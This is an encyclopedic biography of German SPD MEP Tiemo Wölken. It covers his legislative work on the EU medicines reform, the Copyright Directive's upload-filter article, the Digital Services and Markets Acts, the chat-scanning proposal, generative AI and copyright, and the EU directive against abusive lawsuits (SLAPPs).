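# Tiemo Wölken: German Social Democrat and digital-policy legislator in the European Parliament

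## Education, entry into Parliament and committee roles

Tiemo Wölken (born 1985) is a German lawyer and member of the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD) who has sat in the European Parliament since 14 November 2016. The Parliament is directly elected, and its members (MEPs) pass most EU laws jointly with the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments. Like the SPD's other MEPs, Wölken belongs to the Parliament's centre-left group, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D).

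Wölken works mostly on digital law and health. His digital work includes a 2020 report on online platforms, a directive against lawsuits meant to silence critics, AI rules, and a 2025 court action against the European Commission. In health, he steered one of the two laws that make up the EU's medicines reform, which the Parliament formally adopted on 25 November 2026.

### Law studies and local politics

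Wölken studied law at the University of Osnabrück, specialising in European public law, and took a supplementary course in economics there. In 2013 he completed a master's degree in international law at the University of Hull in England.

Wölken has been active in local politics in his home region since 2003, the year he turned 18, and has been a lawyer since 2016, according to *Tiemo Wölken*, a July 2022 biography from the European Centre for Press and Media Freedom. He also entered the European Parliament in 2016, so he has been an MEP for nearly all his time as a lawyer.

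### The seat and the party list

Wölken first entered the Parliament partway through the 2014–2019 term, taking over the seat of Matthias Groote, an SPD member who resigned in 2016 to run for local office. On 16 January 2017, on a proposal from the Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI), the Parliament declared Wölken's mandate valid with effect from 14 November 2016 (European Parliament, 2017).

Germany could fill the seat without a by-election because its MEPs have no constituencies. Before the 2014 vote, the federal returning officer explained that Germany elects its 96 MEPs by proportional representation from lists (Der Bundeswahlleiter, 2014). Each voter has one vote, and there are no directly won seats, unlike in elections to the Bundestag, the national parliament. A party may draw up separate lists for individual federal states or one list for the whole country. Its members or delegates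 choose the candidates beforehand, and seats are filled in list order, so a candidate's place on the list matters more than any personal following.

The SPD uses a single national list and also names substitutes. The candidate register, Der Bundeswahlleiter's *Die Wahlbewerber für die Wahl zum Europäischen Parlament aus der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2014), lists each substitute with the number of the candidate he or she would replace. When an MEP leaves, that person's substitute is first in line, and the next unelected candidate on the list moves up only if no substitute is available. The returning officer removed candidates' names from the online register in December 2014 for data-protection reasons, so the online version does not show whether Wölken entered Parliament as a substitute or as the next candidate on the list.

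He won his first full term in 2019 and a second in 2024. Die Bundeswahlleiterin's *Die Wahlbewerberinnen und Wahlbewerber aus der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2024) places him 12th of 96 on the SPD's list and gives his occupation as "MdEP, Rechtsanwalt" (MEP, lawyer). The SPD won 14 seats, two more than he needed to be elected.

### How an EU law passes

The medicines reform illustrates the full legislative procedure, and the European Parliament's *Revision of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* traces it from the start. On 26 April 2023, the Commission proposed a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and a directive, which each state must first write into its own law. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The Parliament can ask it to do so through a legislative-initiative report, but the report is not binding.

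The Parliament sent both proposals to its environment committee (ENVI), which then also handled public health. Wölken became rapporteur for the regulation, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. Pernille Weiss-Ehler, a Danish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was rapporteur for the directive. ENVI adopted both reports on 19 March 2024. The full Parliament approved them unchanged on 10 April, the regulation by 488 votes to 67 with 34 abstentions.

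European elections followed in June 2024, and the Council did not agree its own position on the file until 4 June 2025. Trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, began on 17 June and ended with a provisional deal in the fourth round, overnight on 10–11 December.

After a trilogue deal, the legislation still needs legal and linguistic checks, formal adoption by both institutions and publication in the Official Journal, according to Alzheimer Europe's *EU institutions conclude trilogue negotiations on the revised pharmaceutical legislation*. The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, while member states get about 18 months to transpose the directive. This stage took most of a year. The Council of the EU added the agreed texts to its announcement of the deal, *‘Pharma package’* (2025), only on 6 March 2026. The Parliament's health committee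 held a roll-call vote on the regulation on 18 March, as the European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2026) records, and the plenary vote came on 25 November, three years and seven months after the Commission's proposal.

### What a rapporteur, a shadow and a coordinator can decide

A rapporteur's main power is over the text. He or she writes the draft, proposes compromises between rival amendments, and speaks for the Parliament in trilogues, but both the committee and the plenary can reject or rewrite the draft. In April 2024 the plenary did neither, so the compromises struck in ENVI held. The directive, under an EPP rapporteur, passed by an almost identical margin (495 to 57, with 45 abstentions), so the majority for the regulation probably reflected broad agreement on the package more than Wölken's personal influence.

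Each of the other political groups appoints a shadow rapporteur to follow the file. Shadows table their group's amendments, attend the compromise talks and advise their colleagues how to vote. They cannot impose a text, but a rapporteur who ignores them risks losing the committee vote. On the medicines directive, which had an EPP rapporteur, the S&D's shadow was the Spanish MEP Nicolás González Casares.

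A group coordinator oversees a political group's work on all the files in a committee. Coordinators bargain over which group gets which report, and each then decides with colleagues who in the group will be rapporteur or shadow rapporteur. They also organise their group's voting line in the committee. A coordinator therefore influences many laws but may not draft any of them.

### Committee seats and coordinator posts

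Wölken has been S&D coordinator in two committees successively, and biographies often confuse the two. The table lists them in order. Its dates for the JURI seats come from Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's own data.

| Period | Committee seats | S&D coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 to 2017 | ENVI | None |
| 2017 to 2019 | Budgets; substitute in JURI | None |
| 2019 to mid-2024 | JURI; ENVI | JURI first, then ENVI by July 2022 |
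| From July 2024 | Substitute in JURI; ENVI; public health | ENVI (as of April 2025) |

Wölken became the Socialist group's coordinator in JURI in the 2019 term and held the post by January 2020. He still held it in June 2021, when the Progressive Governance conference introduced him as the group's legal policy spokesman, a title German politicians commonly use for a coordinator. By July 2022 he was coordinator in ENVI and an ordinary member of JURI, according to his ECPMF biography. He most likely switched in January 2022, when the Parliament carried out the committee reshuffle it holds halfway through each five-year term.

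In spring 2024, the European Parliament's official profile page listed Tiemo Wölken as a full member of the environment committee (ENVI), the legal affairs committee (JURI) and the subcommittee on public health. After that year's election, he became a substitute member of JURI. Substitutes can speak and take on reports, but they vote only when a full member of their group is absent. In December 2024, the Parliament turned the health subcommittee into a full committee (SANT), which took over the medicines reform from ENVI.

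In April 2025, the S&D Group's profile page for Tiemo Wölken listed him as coordinator in ENVI, member of SANT and substitute in JURI. Descriptions of him as the current JURI coordinator are therefore out of date. He probably still holds the ENVI post in late 2026 because the next general reshuffle is not due until early 2027, though groups can replace a coordinator at any time.

From 2019 until 2021 or 2022, Wölken could influence which political group, and which Social Democrat, got a JURI report, including those on digital files. Since mid-2024 he has worked on the committee as a substitute member, while his formal influence within his group has been in environment policy.

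### Health technology assessment and the medicines reform

Wölken's first large health file concerned health technology assessment, in which authorities compare a new medicine or device with existing treatments to help decide what to pay for. Each country used to do this alone, so a manufacturer could face many separate reviews of the same clinical trials. Wölken was the Parliament's lead rapporteur on the regulation that moved part of this work to EU level. It passed in December 2021 and has applied since January 2025, starting with cancer drugs and advanced therapies. National experts now assess the clinical evidence jointly, but each country still decides on price and reimbursement.

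The medicines reform is much broader, and the Council of the EU calls it the first major revision of EU pharmaceutical law since 2004. Wölken's regulation covers the European Medicines Agency and EU-wide authorisation, and it replaces the separate laws on medicines for children and for rare diseases. Under the December 2025 agreement, a drug for a rare disease that has no existing treatment can get up to eleven years of market exclusivity. Companies must keep shortage prevention plans for critical products. *La Eurocámara aprueba la reforma farmacéutica que reforzará el acceso* (Europa Press, 2026) reported after the final vote that national authorities will also be able to require companies to supply enough medicine for patients' needs.

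The reform's most unusual element is a voucher meant to encourage new antibiotics. Doctors hold a new antibiotic in reserve so that bacteria do not become resistant to it, so its maker sells little. The voucher gives the developer one extra year of protection from competition, which it can use on any product it chooses. This costs the EU budget nothing directly, but health systems that buy the chosen product bear the cost because cheaper copies arrive a year later. Wölken, who also co-chairs an informal group of MEPs on antimicrobial resistance, defended the voucher in the S&D Group's *S&Ds celebrate pharma package adoption* by pointing to more than 35,000 deaths a year in the EU from resistant infections.

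For ordinary new medicines, the package bars competitors from using the company's trial data for eight years and from selling copies for one more year. Extensions can bring the total to eleven years, for instance when a drug meets an unmet medical need. The directive sets these periods, so Weiss-Ehler and her successor, Dolors Montserrat, were more responsible for them than Wölken was. Montserrat, a Spanish EPP member, took over after the 2024 election.

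Wölken called the adoption "a major victory for citizens" and credited "progressives" with the measures on shortages. Montserrat, from the rival group, also claimed the reform as a win for faster and fairer access. Both groups had rapporteurs, so neither can plausibly claim sole credit. The German pharmaceutical industry association BPI was less enthusiastic. Its statement on the day of the vote was titled *Gute Voraussetzungen, noch keine Verbesserungen* ("good conditions, no improvements yet"). That is fair at least on timing, because Alzheimer Europe expected the new rules to phase in up to 2029, so their effect on shortages or antibiotic research will take years to measure.

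### The 2025 coalition talks

After the German federal election of February 2025, Wölken joined the SPD's team in the working group on digital policy during coalition talks with the Christian Democrats under Friedrich Merz. Such groups draft the chapters of a coalition agreement, which party leaders then settle. The agreement guides the government's positions in Brussels as well as its national laws, so the talks gave Wölken a chance to influence how Germany would later act in the Council, with which he otherwise negotiates in trilogues as an MEP.

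## Platform rules and copyright

Wölken's work on platform law began with the EU Copyright Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2016, two months before he took his seat. It became law in 2019 despite his opposition. He objected mainly to one article, which changed who is liable for what users upload.

### How Article 17 works

Until then, under the E-Commerce Directive of 2000, most websites that stored users' uploads were not liable for an illegal upload as long as they did not know about it and removed it promptly after finding out. A record company that found its song on a video site had to report each copy.

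Article 17 of the Copyright Directive (Article 13 in the drafts) replaced that rule for services such as YouTube, which make money by organising and promoting large amounts of user uploads. It works in four steps:

1. When a user uploads a protected work, the law treats the platform itself as making the work public. The platform therefore needs permission, and the old exemption no longer protects it.
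2. The platform must make its "best efforts" to get a licence from the rights holder.
3. Without a licence, the platform is liable unless it can show that it made its best efforts to block the specific works that rights holders had identified to it.
4. After a complaint about a work, the platform must remove it quickly and try to stop anyone from uploading it again.

Services less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

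Critics expected the third and fourth steps to lead to upload filters, software that checks material for infringement before or as a user posts it. The final article does not prescribe any technology, but no large platform could compare every upload with every protected work by hand. *Article 17 is coming. Will the Internet change?* (Seulberger and Pravemann, 2019) describes the fear that liability would push platforms into automatic checks. Platforms have an incentive to block too much, because they can owe damages for a missed infringement but lose almost nothing by wrongly blocking a joke. Software also handles context poorly. Felix Reda, then a Pirate Party MEP, argued in a Greens/EFA statement that algorithms cannot tell an infringement from a lawful parody.

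Rights holders also had a serious case. Platforms earned advertising money from music and films that users uploaded, but the hosting exemption let them offer low licence fees or none. A rights holder who refused their terms could only pursue copies one by one. The music industry called the lost income the "value gap", and making platforms liable would give it bargaining power. According to a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on the vote, most people accepted the aim of helping creators and opposed only the filters.

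### Wölken's alternative and the 2019 vote

Wölken took different positions in his early amendments. In April 2017, in the legal affairs committee, he proposed keeping the article, including its reference to content-recognition technology, but limiting blocking to works that rights holders had specifically notified. In June, in the civil liberties committee, he proposed deleting the article. Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2016/0280(COD)* lists both sets. Eight of the 24 concern teaching and would have extended the copyright exception for schools to museums, libraries and archives.

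By September 2018 he had a full alternative, set out in the European Parliament's *Copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2018). Platforms would still have had to license works when rights holders asked. But rights holders, not platforms, would have looked for infringements, and only after upload. Platforms would have given them an automated way to inspect uploads and paid for the inspections. Users would have had at least 48 hours to respond to a removal request, and the material would have stayed online in the meantime. Claimants who repeatedly made bad requests would have temporarily lost access to the system.

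The plan also included a copyright exception for people who upload works non-commercially, with the revenue going to the rights holder through a collecting society. Complete, unaltered copies did not qualify. This would have protected remixes and parodies much better than the Commission's draft. The plan's weak point was that a pirated film could have stayed up for two days, although its owner could have had it delisted from search results sooner.

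On 12 September 2018 the Parliament instead adopted a position based on a text by the rapporteur, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss, which kept platforms liable.

In a tweet of 20 February 2019, reproduced by Basic Tutorials, Wölken accused Chancellor Angela Merkel of insisting on upload filters and ignoring the concerns of Katarina Barley, the SPD justice minister. He also pointed out that the Christian Democrats and the SPD had rejected compulsory filters as disproportionate in their coalition agreement. But his own party was part of Merkel's government, and according to bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, Barley was prepared to vote for the reform in the Council despite her repeated objections to the article.

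The final vote was on 26 March 2019. MEPs first decided, by a margin of five, not to consider amendments, so they never voted separately on deleting the article. They then passed the directive by 348 votes to 274, with 36 abstentions, according to *Fateful Day* (2019), an account by leistungsschutzrecht.info, which opposed the directive. Wölken voted to allow amendments and against the directive, as did nearly all the SPD's MEPs, according to SaveYourInternet's campaign list *Germany*.

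### The Court of Justice's ruling

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the blocking duties as a breach of freedom of expression. The Court dismissed the case on 26 April 2022 in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), but accepted much of the critics' description. It found that platforms receiving very large numbers of uploads have to check them in advance, that they can do so only with automatic recognition and filtering tools, and that this restricts freedom of expression.

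The Court upheld the article because of its safeguards. Users keep the right to quote and parody, platforms need to act only on information from rights holders, and users can complain about wrongful blocking. The Court added that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful material is incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block material if the platform would have to make its own legal assessment to know whether the material is unlawful.

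So Wölken's side was right that the article would lead to filters, but wrong if it expected the Court to strike the article down. The ruling protects parody in principle, but the Court set no acceptable error rate, and users still have to complain to restore lawful clips that a filter blocks.

### The 2020 report on online platforms

In 2020, the Commission was preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA), a general law on the duties of online platforms, and three parliamentary committees wrote reports to influence it. As rapporteur, Wölken drafted JURI's legislative-initiative report, which covered civil and commercial law. At the committee's first discussion of the draft in May, he argued for a regulation, and the Commission's representative welcomed the draft, according to Agence Europe's *Digital Services Act, Tiemo Wölken confirms his preference for a regulation*. The plenary adopted the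 report on 20 October by 637 votes to 26, with 28 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Digital Services Act*.

The European Parliament's resolution *Digital Services Act* (2020) contains a complete draft regulation centred on a "notice and action" procedure. Anyone could report content by supplying a link, a reason and evidence. The platform would tell the uploader, who could reply before qualified staff made a decision. The content would stay online in the meantime unless it was manifestly illegal. The procedure is close to Wölken's 2018 copyright plan but covers every kind of illegal content.

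The resolution opposed any duty to use fully automated checks before publication "unless otherwise specified in existing Union law". That exception left Article 17 in place, so Wölken, who opposed the article, could tell the French news service Electron Libre that his proposals did not conflict with it. The exception also limited what he achieved, since the filters he had campaigned against could stay.

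The Parliament wanted platforms to get users' consent before targeting them with advertising based on their online behaviour, and asked the Commission to consider phasing out targeted advertising and eventually banning it. It also wanted users to be able to turn off every form of recommendation except chronological order.

Another demand, for interoperability, can be traced to Wölken himself. Parltrack's *17 Amendments of Tiemo WÖLKEN related to 2020/2019(INL)* lists the amendments he tabled after presenting his draft, ten of them on interoperability. These ten would have required powerful platforms to open a technical interface so that users of rival services could connect with theirs. The final resolution contains this demand in almost the same words.

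### What the Digital Services Act adopted

The DSA became law in October 2022 and has applied in full since February 2024. The table compares it with the resolution.

| Subject | 2020 resolution | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Uploader can reply before the platform decides | Uploader receives reasons after the decision |
| Content under review | Stays online unless manifestly illegal | No such rule |
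| Appeals to the platform | Compulsory for powerful platforms; a human makes the final decision | Compulsory for all but small platforms; software cannot decide alone |
| Outside disputes | Independent bodies, with funding from powerful platforms | Certified bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platform |
| Filtering | No new duty to filter; no voluntary upload filters either | No general duty to monitor; voluntary filters remain legal |
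| Targeted advertising | Only with consent; Commission to assess a ban | Ban on profiling minors or using sensitive data, such as religion or health, to target adverts |
| Recommendations | Only with consent; chronological option | Platforms explain their criteria; the largest offer one option without profiling |
| Interoperability | Compulsory for powerful platforms | Not included |

The two texts are most alike on procedure and differ most on how platforms make money. The DSA still allows platforms to profile adults for advertising, within data-protection law, and to keep personalised feeds as the default.

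If a platform removes a user's satirical picture of a mayor after the mayor's office reports it as defamatory, it must tell the user why, including which law or rule the picture broke, whether software played a part, and how to appeal. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the review, and if the complaint is sound, the platform must restore the picture without undue delay.

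If the platform refuses, the user can take the dispute to a certified body of their choice, which normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The user pays nothing or a small fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The platform does not have to follow the decision, and the user can go to court at any stage.

Under Wölken's draft, a picture that drew a complaint would have stayed online while the platform assessed it, unless the picture was manifestly illegal. This matters for satire and news, which, if removed, may lose most of their audience before an appeal succeeds. However, a defamatory post could also keep spreading while the platform decides.

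It is hard to say how much of the DSA comes from Wölken. The Commission was already working on it, two other committees had sent their own demands, and the Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose was the Parliament's rapporteur on the law. Parltrack lists 93 amendments to the DSA under Wölken's name, but MEPs often co-sign amendments and the website credits each signatory, so the count shows that he was involved but not how many he wrote. For example, an earlier version of his 2018 copyright plan had three signatories and the one put to the plenary had 51, so 48 MEPs gained six amendments each by adding their names.

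### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the DSA's companion law, sets competition rules for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Wölken wrote JURI's advisory opinion on it for the internal market committee. Wölken (2021) welcomed the Commission's proposal in *Stellungnahme des Rechtsausschusses*. His main concern was that the rules would become outdated, and he called for "a flexible framework that will not be obsolete in a few years", according to Agence Europe's *DMA, Tiemo Wölken calls for a rolling text*.

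The final law partly meets that concern, because the Commission can update the gatekeepers' duties after a market investigation without a full legislative procedure. It also makes gatekeepers open their messaging services to rivals that ask. Wölken had wanted broader interoperability in the DSA, covering a platform's main functions.

### The proposal on child sexual abuse material

The Commission's 2022 proposal against online child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", revived the argument about filters and extended it to private messages. It would have allowed authorities to order services to search these messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. Software would have had to check encrypted messages on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption.

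Parltrack lists 203 amendments by Wölken on this file, which are probably part of a joint package. Parltrack's *Activities of Paul TANG related to 2022/0155(COD)* lists 206 for Paul Tang, the Dutch S&D shadow rapporteur, and *204 Amendments of Alex AGIUS SALIBA related to 2022/0155(COD)* lists almost as many for a Maltese colleague. Both lists begin with amendment 337. The count therefore does not show Wölken's own view on encryption. The resolution he steered in 2020 is a better guide to his general approach, since it called for protecting children online without general monitoring or filtering duties.

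Supporters of scanning argue that it finds victims and offenders who would otherwise go unnoticed. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, considers matching against known images effective and compatible with privacy, according to anoni.net's Chinese-language digest *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026). In the negotiations, Spain pointed to more than 1,000 abuse videos that Spanish campaigners had found on TikTok. Opponents reply that scanning everyone's device amounts to mass interception, as a group of security researchers concluded in 2021. The two sides are partly discussing different things. The TikTok videos don't support the case for searching encrypted messages, and matching known images on unencrypted services does not break encryption.

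By late 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). An interim law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The remaining dispute is about the permanent rules. The Parliament insists on targeted searches approved by a judge, which the Council and the Commission oppose, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). At least nine governments want companies to be allowed to search for new images and grooming as well as known material. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), Breyer, a former MEP who campaigns against the proposal, publicised a letter from nearly 600 scientists opposing indiscriminate scanning. The next trilogue is due on 8 December 2026.

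### Generative AI and copyright

The Copyright Directive that Wölken voted against also contains a rule that AI companies now rely on. Under this rule, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rights holder has objected. For works online, the objection must be machine-readable. Courts are now considering how far the rule covers the training of AI models and what counts as a valid objection.

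In 2025 Voss drafted a report on copyright and generative AI for JURI. Wölken was the first signatory of a set of Social Democratic amendments, which appear in the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025). In one of them, the signatories argued that Europe needs fairly paid creators if it wants good training data. This argument is practical as well as moral, though it depends on AI companies not simply training on material from elsewhere.

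Before the plenary vote in March 2026, Wölken defended the mining exception, warning that abolishing it would leave AI models in Europe in deep legal uncertainty. According to heise's *AI and Copyright*, he wanted additional rules on transparency and payment, and favoured collective agreements between AI companies and the societies that represent creators. Voss, his opponent on upload filters, also favoured such agreements. heise pointed out that they are difficult to reach because AI companies have plenty of money and little reason to hurry.

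Wölken was also worried about AI summaries that answer a reader's question without sending the reader to the newspaper that reported the story. "Nothing less than the viability of news media is at stake," he said. He asked the Commission to examine as a top priority whether chatbots and AI search features fall under the DSA and the DMA.

The Parliament adopted the report on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. In *"Voss Report" receives overwhelming majority!* (2026), the Authors' Rights Initiative, a German lobby group for creators, credits Wölken with a leading role in the committee negotiations. In the non-binding resolution, Parliament asks the Commission to examine payment for past uses of protected works and proposes that the EU's intellectual property office keep a register of objections to AI training, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial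 intelligence*. In its reply of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) shared the aim of keeping copyright law relevant but stressed that the directive's mining exceptions were there to support research and innovation.

### False copyright complaints against journalists

In June 2025 Wölken returned to his old theme after someone used copyright complaints to hide an investigation into online gambling. In March, the journalism group Investigate Europe and its partners had linked the company Soft2Bet to more than 100 betting sites that national authorities had blacklisted. Peigné (2025) reported in *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* that unknown people then sent Google more than 50 takedown notices under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

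In 39 cases the senders posed as Investigate Europe and accused its own partners of copying. Others copied the articles to the blogging site Tumblr, backdated the posts and claimed they were the originals. Google removed articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia from its search results. The outlets got them restored, but more false complaints followed. Nobody has shown who sent the notices. Soft2Bet did not answer questions about them and had earlier denied any wrongdoing over the gambling sites. Google said it uses automated and human review to detect fraudulent requests, and that targets of false claims can ask for another review.

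Wölken told Investigate Europe that it was "simply too easy to subtly bury an unwelcome piece of reporting" and blamed automated systems that were "clearly not up to the task". On Bluesky, he linked the case to upload filters, sarcastically calling them unproblematic.

The comparison is limited because Google removed these articles from search results after complaints under an American law that predates Article 17 by two decades, and no upload filter blocked them. The case is a warning about notice systems, including the kind Wölken had proposed as an alternative to filters. His 2018 plan had two relevant protections, the 48-hour period for a reply and the suspension of abusive claimants, though suspensions would do little against people who keep inventing new identities. The tactic was still in use in August 2026, when Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets*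 (2026) quoted its researcher Alberto Fittarelli as saying that review systems tend to accept superficial evidence and leave the victims to prove that the work is theirs.

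## The directive against abusive lawsuits

Wölken worked on abusive lawsuits from 2021 to 2024. He first co-wrote a resolution to request an EU law against them, then served as rapporteur on the law itself. Campaigners call such a case a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP. The claimant's main aim is to silence a critic, which is possible without winning because the cost of defending the case may persuade a journalist to withdraw an article and drop the next one.

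### How costs silence people

The best-known target in Europe was Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese investigative journalist who died in a car bombing in October 2017 with more than 40 libel suits pending against her. The directive is nicknamed "Daphne's law" after her (Bodrero, 2026, *Contrasto alle Slapp, la legge (imperfetta) in onore di Daphne Caruana Galizia*).

One of her subjects was Pilatus Bank, a private bank in Malta. In 2017 its lawyers threatened other Maltese news outlets with lawsuits abroad, and several outlets altered or removed articles about the bank. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result, so a small newspaper could win there and still owe more than it could afford. No judge ever heard the claims, so it is not certain that the outlets would have won. The European Central Bank withdrew Pilatus's licence in November 2018, which suggests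 that the public had good reason to read about the bank.

Nobody knows how common abusive lawsuits are. The European Parliament's July 2023 press release *Protection of journalists in the EU* put the peak at 114 cases in 2020, using figures from the Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, a group of NGOs. By February 2024 Wölken was citing a record 160 cases in one year. These counts include only cases that campaigners hear about, so part of the rise may come from better reporting. They can also miss cases where a journalist withdraws an article after a lawyer's letter.

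### From the 2021 resolution to the final vote

Wölken wrote the 2021 report with Roberta Metsola, a Maltese EPP member who became President of the Parliament in January 2022. The legal affairs and civil liberties committees backed their draft by 63 votes to 9, with 10 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs want protection for media, NGOs and civil society from abusive lawsuits*. The plenary adopted it on 11 November 2021 with 444 votes in favour.

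The report already proposed most of the measures in the later directive: early dismissal, payment of the victim's costs and sanctions for claimants. It also asked for a rule that defamation cases be heard in the courts of the defendant's home country, under that country's law. The two rapporteurs saw a risk that an authoritarian government might use anti-SLAPP rules to shield organisations it had set up, and asked for safeguards.

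The Commission proposed a directive in April 2022. It covered only civil cases with a cross-border element, because the treaty article it was based on limits EU legislation on civil procedure to such cases. For domestic cases, the Commission issued a non-binding recommendation to governments.

The Council agreed its position on 9 June 2023. Swedish justice minister Gunnar Strömmer, who chaired the talks, said the position balanced protecting victims against access to justice by limiting early dismissal and compensation and leaving governments more flexibility, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council ready to negotiate with European Parliament on ‘anti-SLAPPs’ directive*. Wölken called the Council "disappointingly unambitious".

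His own text had little trouble in the Parliament:

| Date | Step | For | Against | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2023 | Legal affairs committee (JURI) | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 July 2023 | Plenary, negotiating mandate | 498 | 33 | 105 |
| 27 February 2024 | Plenary, final text | 546 | 47 | 31 |

Wölken's counterpart in the trilogue, held between the two plenary votes, was the Spanish minister Félix Bolaños García. They reached a deal on 29 November 2023, according to European Sources Online. The final text received 48 more votes than the mandate, and 74 fewer members abstained. One plausible reason is that the compromise was milder.

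The Council approved the text on 19 March 2024. Denmark does not take part in EU laws of this kind (EAPIL, *SLAPPs Directive Adopted*, 2024), but Ireland chose to take part in this one. The directive therefore binds 26 of the 27 member states.

### How the directive works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* gives courts tools against abusive lawsuits and leaves much of the detail to national law. A hypothetical case shows how these tools work together. A freelance journalist in Lyon publishes an online article saying that a property company in Malta bribed a planning official. The company sues her in Malta for €2 million and brings separate suits against her editor and the website's host.

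The journalist qualifies for protection because an allegation of corruption is a matter of public interest. A blogger, academic or protester would qualify too, since the directive covers anyone who speaks or acts on such a matter and does not define "journalist". People who help, such as the editor and the hosting firm, can also use it. The directive does not cover gossip that merely satisfies curiosity about someone's private life. It also does not apply to criminal cases, which is a large gap because defamation is a crime in most member states. If the company brought a criminal case against the journalist instead, the directive would not protect her.

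The journalist's case counts as cross-border because she lives in France and the court is in Malta. Every case qualifies unless both parties live in the same country as the court and all other relevant elements are also there. If she lived in Valletta, her protection would depend on whether any of those other elements were outside Malta. A bribe paid through a bank in Luxembourg might be enough, but the judge would decide.

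She can then ask the court to dismiss the claim early. The company must show that its claim is not "manifestly unfounded". If she has published bank records and the company offers nothing to contradict them, the judge may dismiss the case, though the company can appeal. If the company produces an invoice suggesting that the payment was an ordinary fee, the case will probably continue. A bad motive alone is not grounds for early dismissal, so a rich claimant with competent lawyers can often get past this stage by finding one arguable point.

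While the case continues, the court may order the company to provide security (money or a guarantee) to cover her estimated costs. This protects her if the company refuses to pay or has no assets left. Press-freedom groups and trade unions with a recognised interest may support her in court if she agrees.

The company might drop the case after a year, just before judgment. In some countries a claimant could do this to avoid paying the defendant's costs. Under the directive she can still ask the court to find the proceedings abusive, meaning that their main purpose was to prevent or punish public debate and that the claim was at least partly unfounded. An excessive demand and several suits over the same matter are both signs of abuse. If the court finds abuse, it can order the company to pay all her legal fees, unless they are excessive, even where national fee tables normally allow less.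 It can also impose a penalty or an equally effective measure, such as publishing the decision.

The result would change if an American company sued her in the United States and won. A French court would have to refuse to enforce the judgment if the case was manifestly unfounded or abusive under French law. She could also sue the company in Lyon for her losses and costs, even before the American case ended, unless France chose to make her wait. Suing in Lyon would help most if the company had assets in the EU, where she could collect the money.

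Greenpeace International, based in Amsterdam, is trying to use this protection against the American pipeline company Energy Transfer, which it sued in the Netherlands in February 2025. The next month, a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace organisations to pay Energy Transfer more than $660 million over pipeline protests, but the judge later cut the award roughly in half. The Dutch case tests how much protection the rules offer in a country that was late in writing them into its own law.

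### What Wölken won and lost

The table compares Wölken's mandate for the trilogue with the result. The demand on threats appears in the European Parliament's *Protection of journalists and human rights defenders* (2024), which contains the amendments of July 2023.

| Subject | Parliament's mandate | Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border cases | Also cases about online material relevant to more than one country | All cases except those with every relevant element in one country |
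| Threats to sue | Part of the directive's stated purpose | Safeguards start only when the claimant sues |
| Early dismissal | Claimant must show that the claim is not manifestly unfounded | Essentially the same |
| Victim's costs | Claimant pays in full | Court can order full payment, except for excessive legal fees |
| Compensation | Victim can claim, including for psychological harm | One possible measure, if national law provides for it |
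| Defamation suits | Only in the defendant's national courts | No such rule |
| Judgments from outside the EU | No recognition; victim can claim compensation at home | Same, if the case was unfounded or abusive |
| Help for victims | Financial, legal and psychological assistance | Information in one place about whatever help exists |
| Records | EU register of SLAPPs | States publish final appeal judgments and report available data |

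Wölken kept most of the procedural provisions but few of those that would have cost governments money. In his speech before the final vote, he called the result "a major win" and singled out the cross-border definition as crucial because it determines how many victims the directive covers. The definition is broad but less predictable than the Parliament's version. A suit between two Maltese parties over an online article about EU-wide money laundering would clearly have qualified as cross-border under the Parliament's mandate, but under the directive a judge has to decide whether the foreign aspect of the story is a "relevant element".

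The directive also lacks a rule on threats to sue. The Maltese outlets in the Pilatus affair changed their articles before anyone sued them, so under it they would have had no claim to dismiss and no costs to recover. The directive might still have made them bolder, because they would have known they could contest an American judgment at home.

His largest loss was the Parliament's rule on home courts, which would have forced the Maltese company in the example to sue the journalist in France, where she knows the language and can find a lawyer more easily. Under existing EU law, a person or company can sue over an online article in the country where their main interests lie and claim there for all the damage, so the company can sue her in Malta.

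Just before the final vote, Commissioner Virginijus Sinkevičius agreed that such rules were important, according to the European Parliament's *Schutz von Journalisten und Menschenrechtsverteidigern vor offenkundig unbegründeten oder missbräuchlichen Gerichtsverfahren* (2024). But he said that they belonged in the EU's general regulations on jurisdiction and applicable law, known as Brussels Ia and Rome II, and that the Commission first had to assess their effects. He promised reports on both regulations with a particular focus on SLAPPs, but did not promise a proposal to change them.

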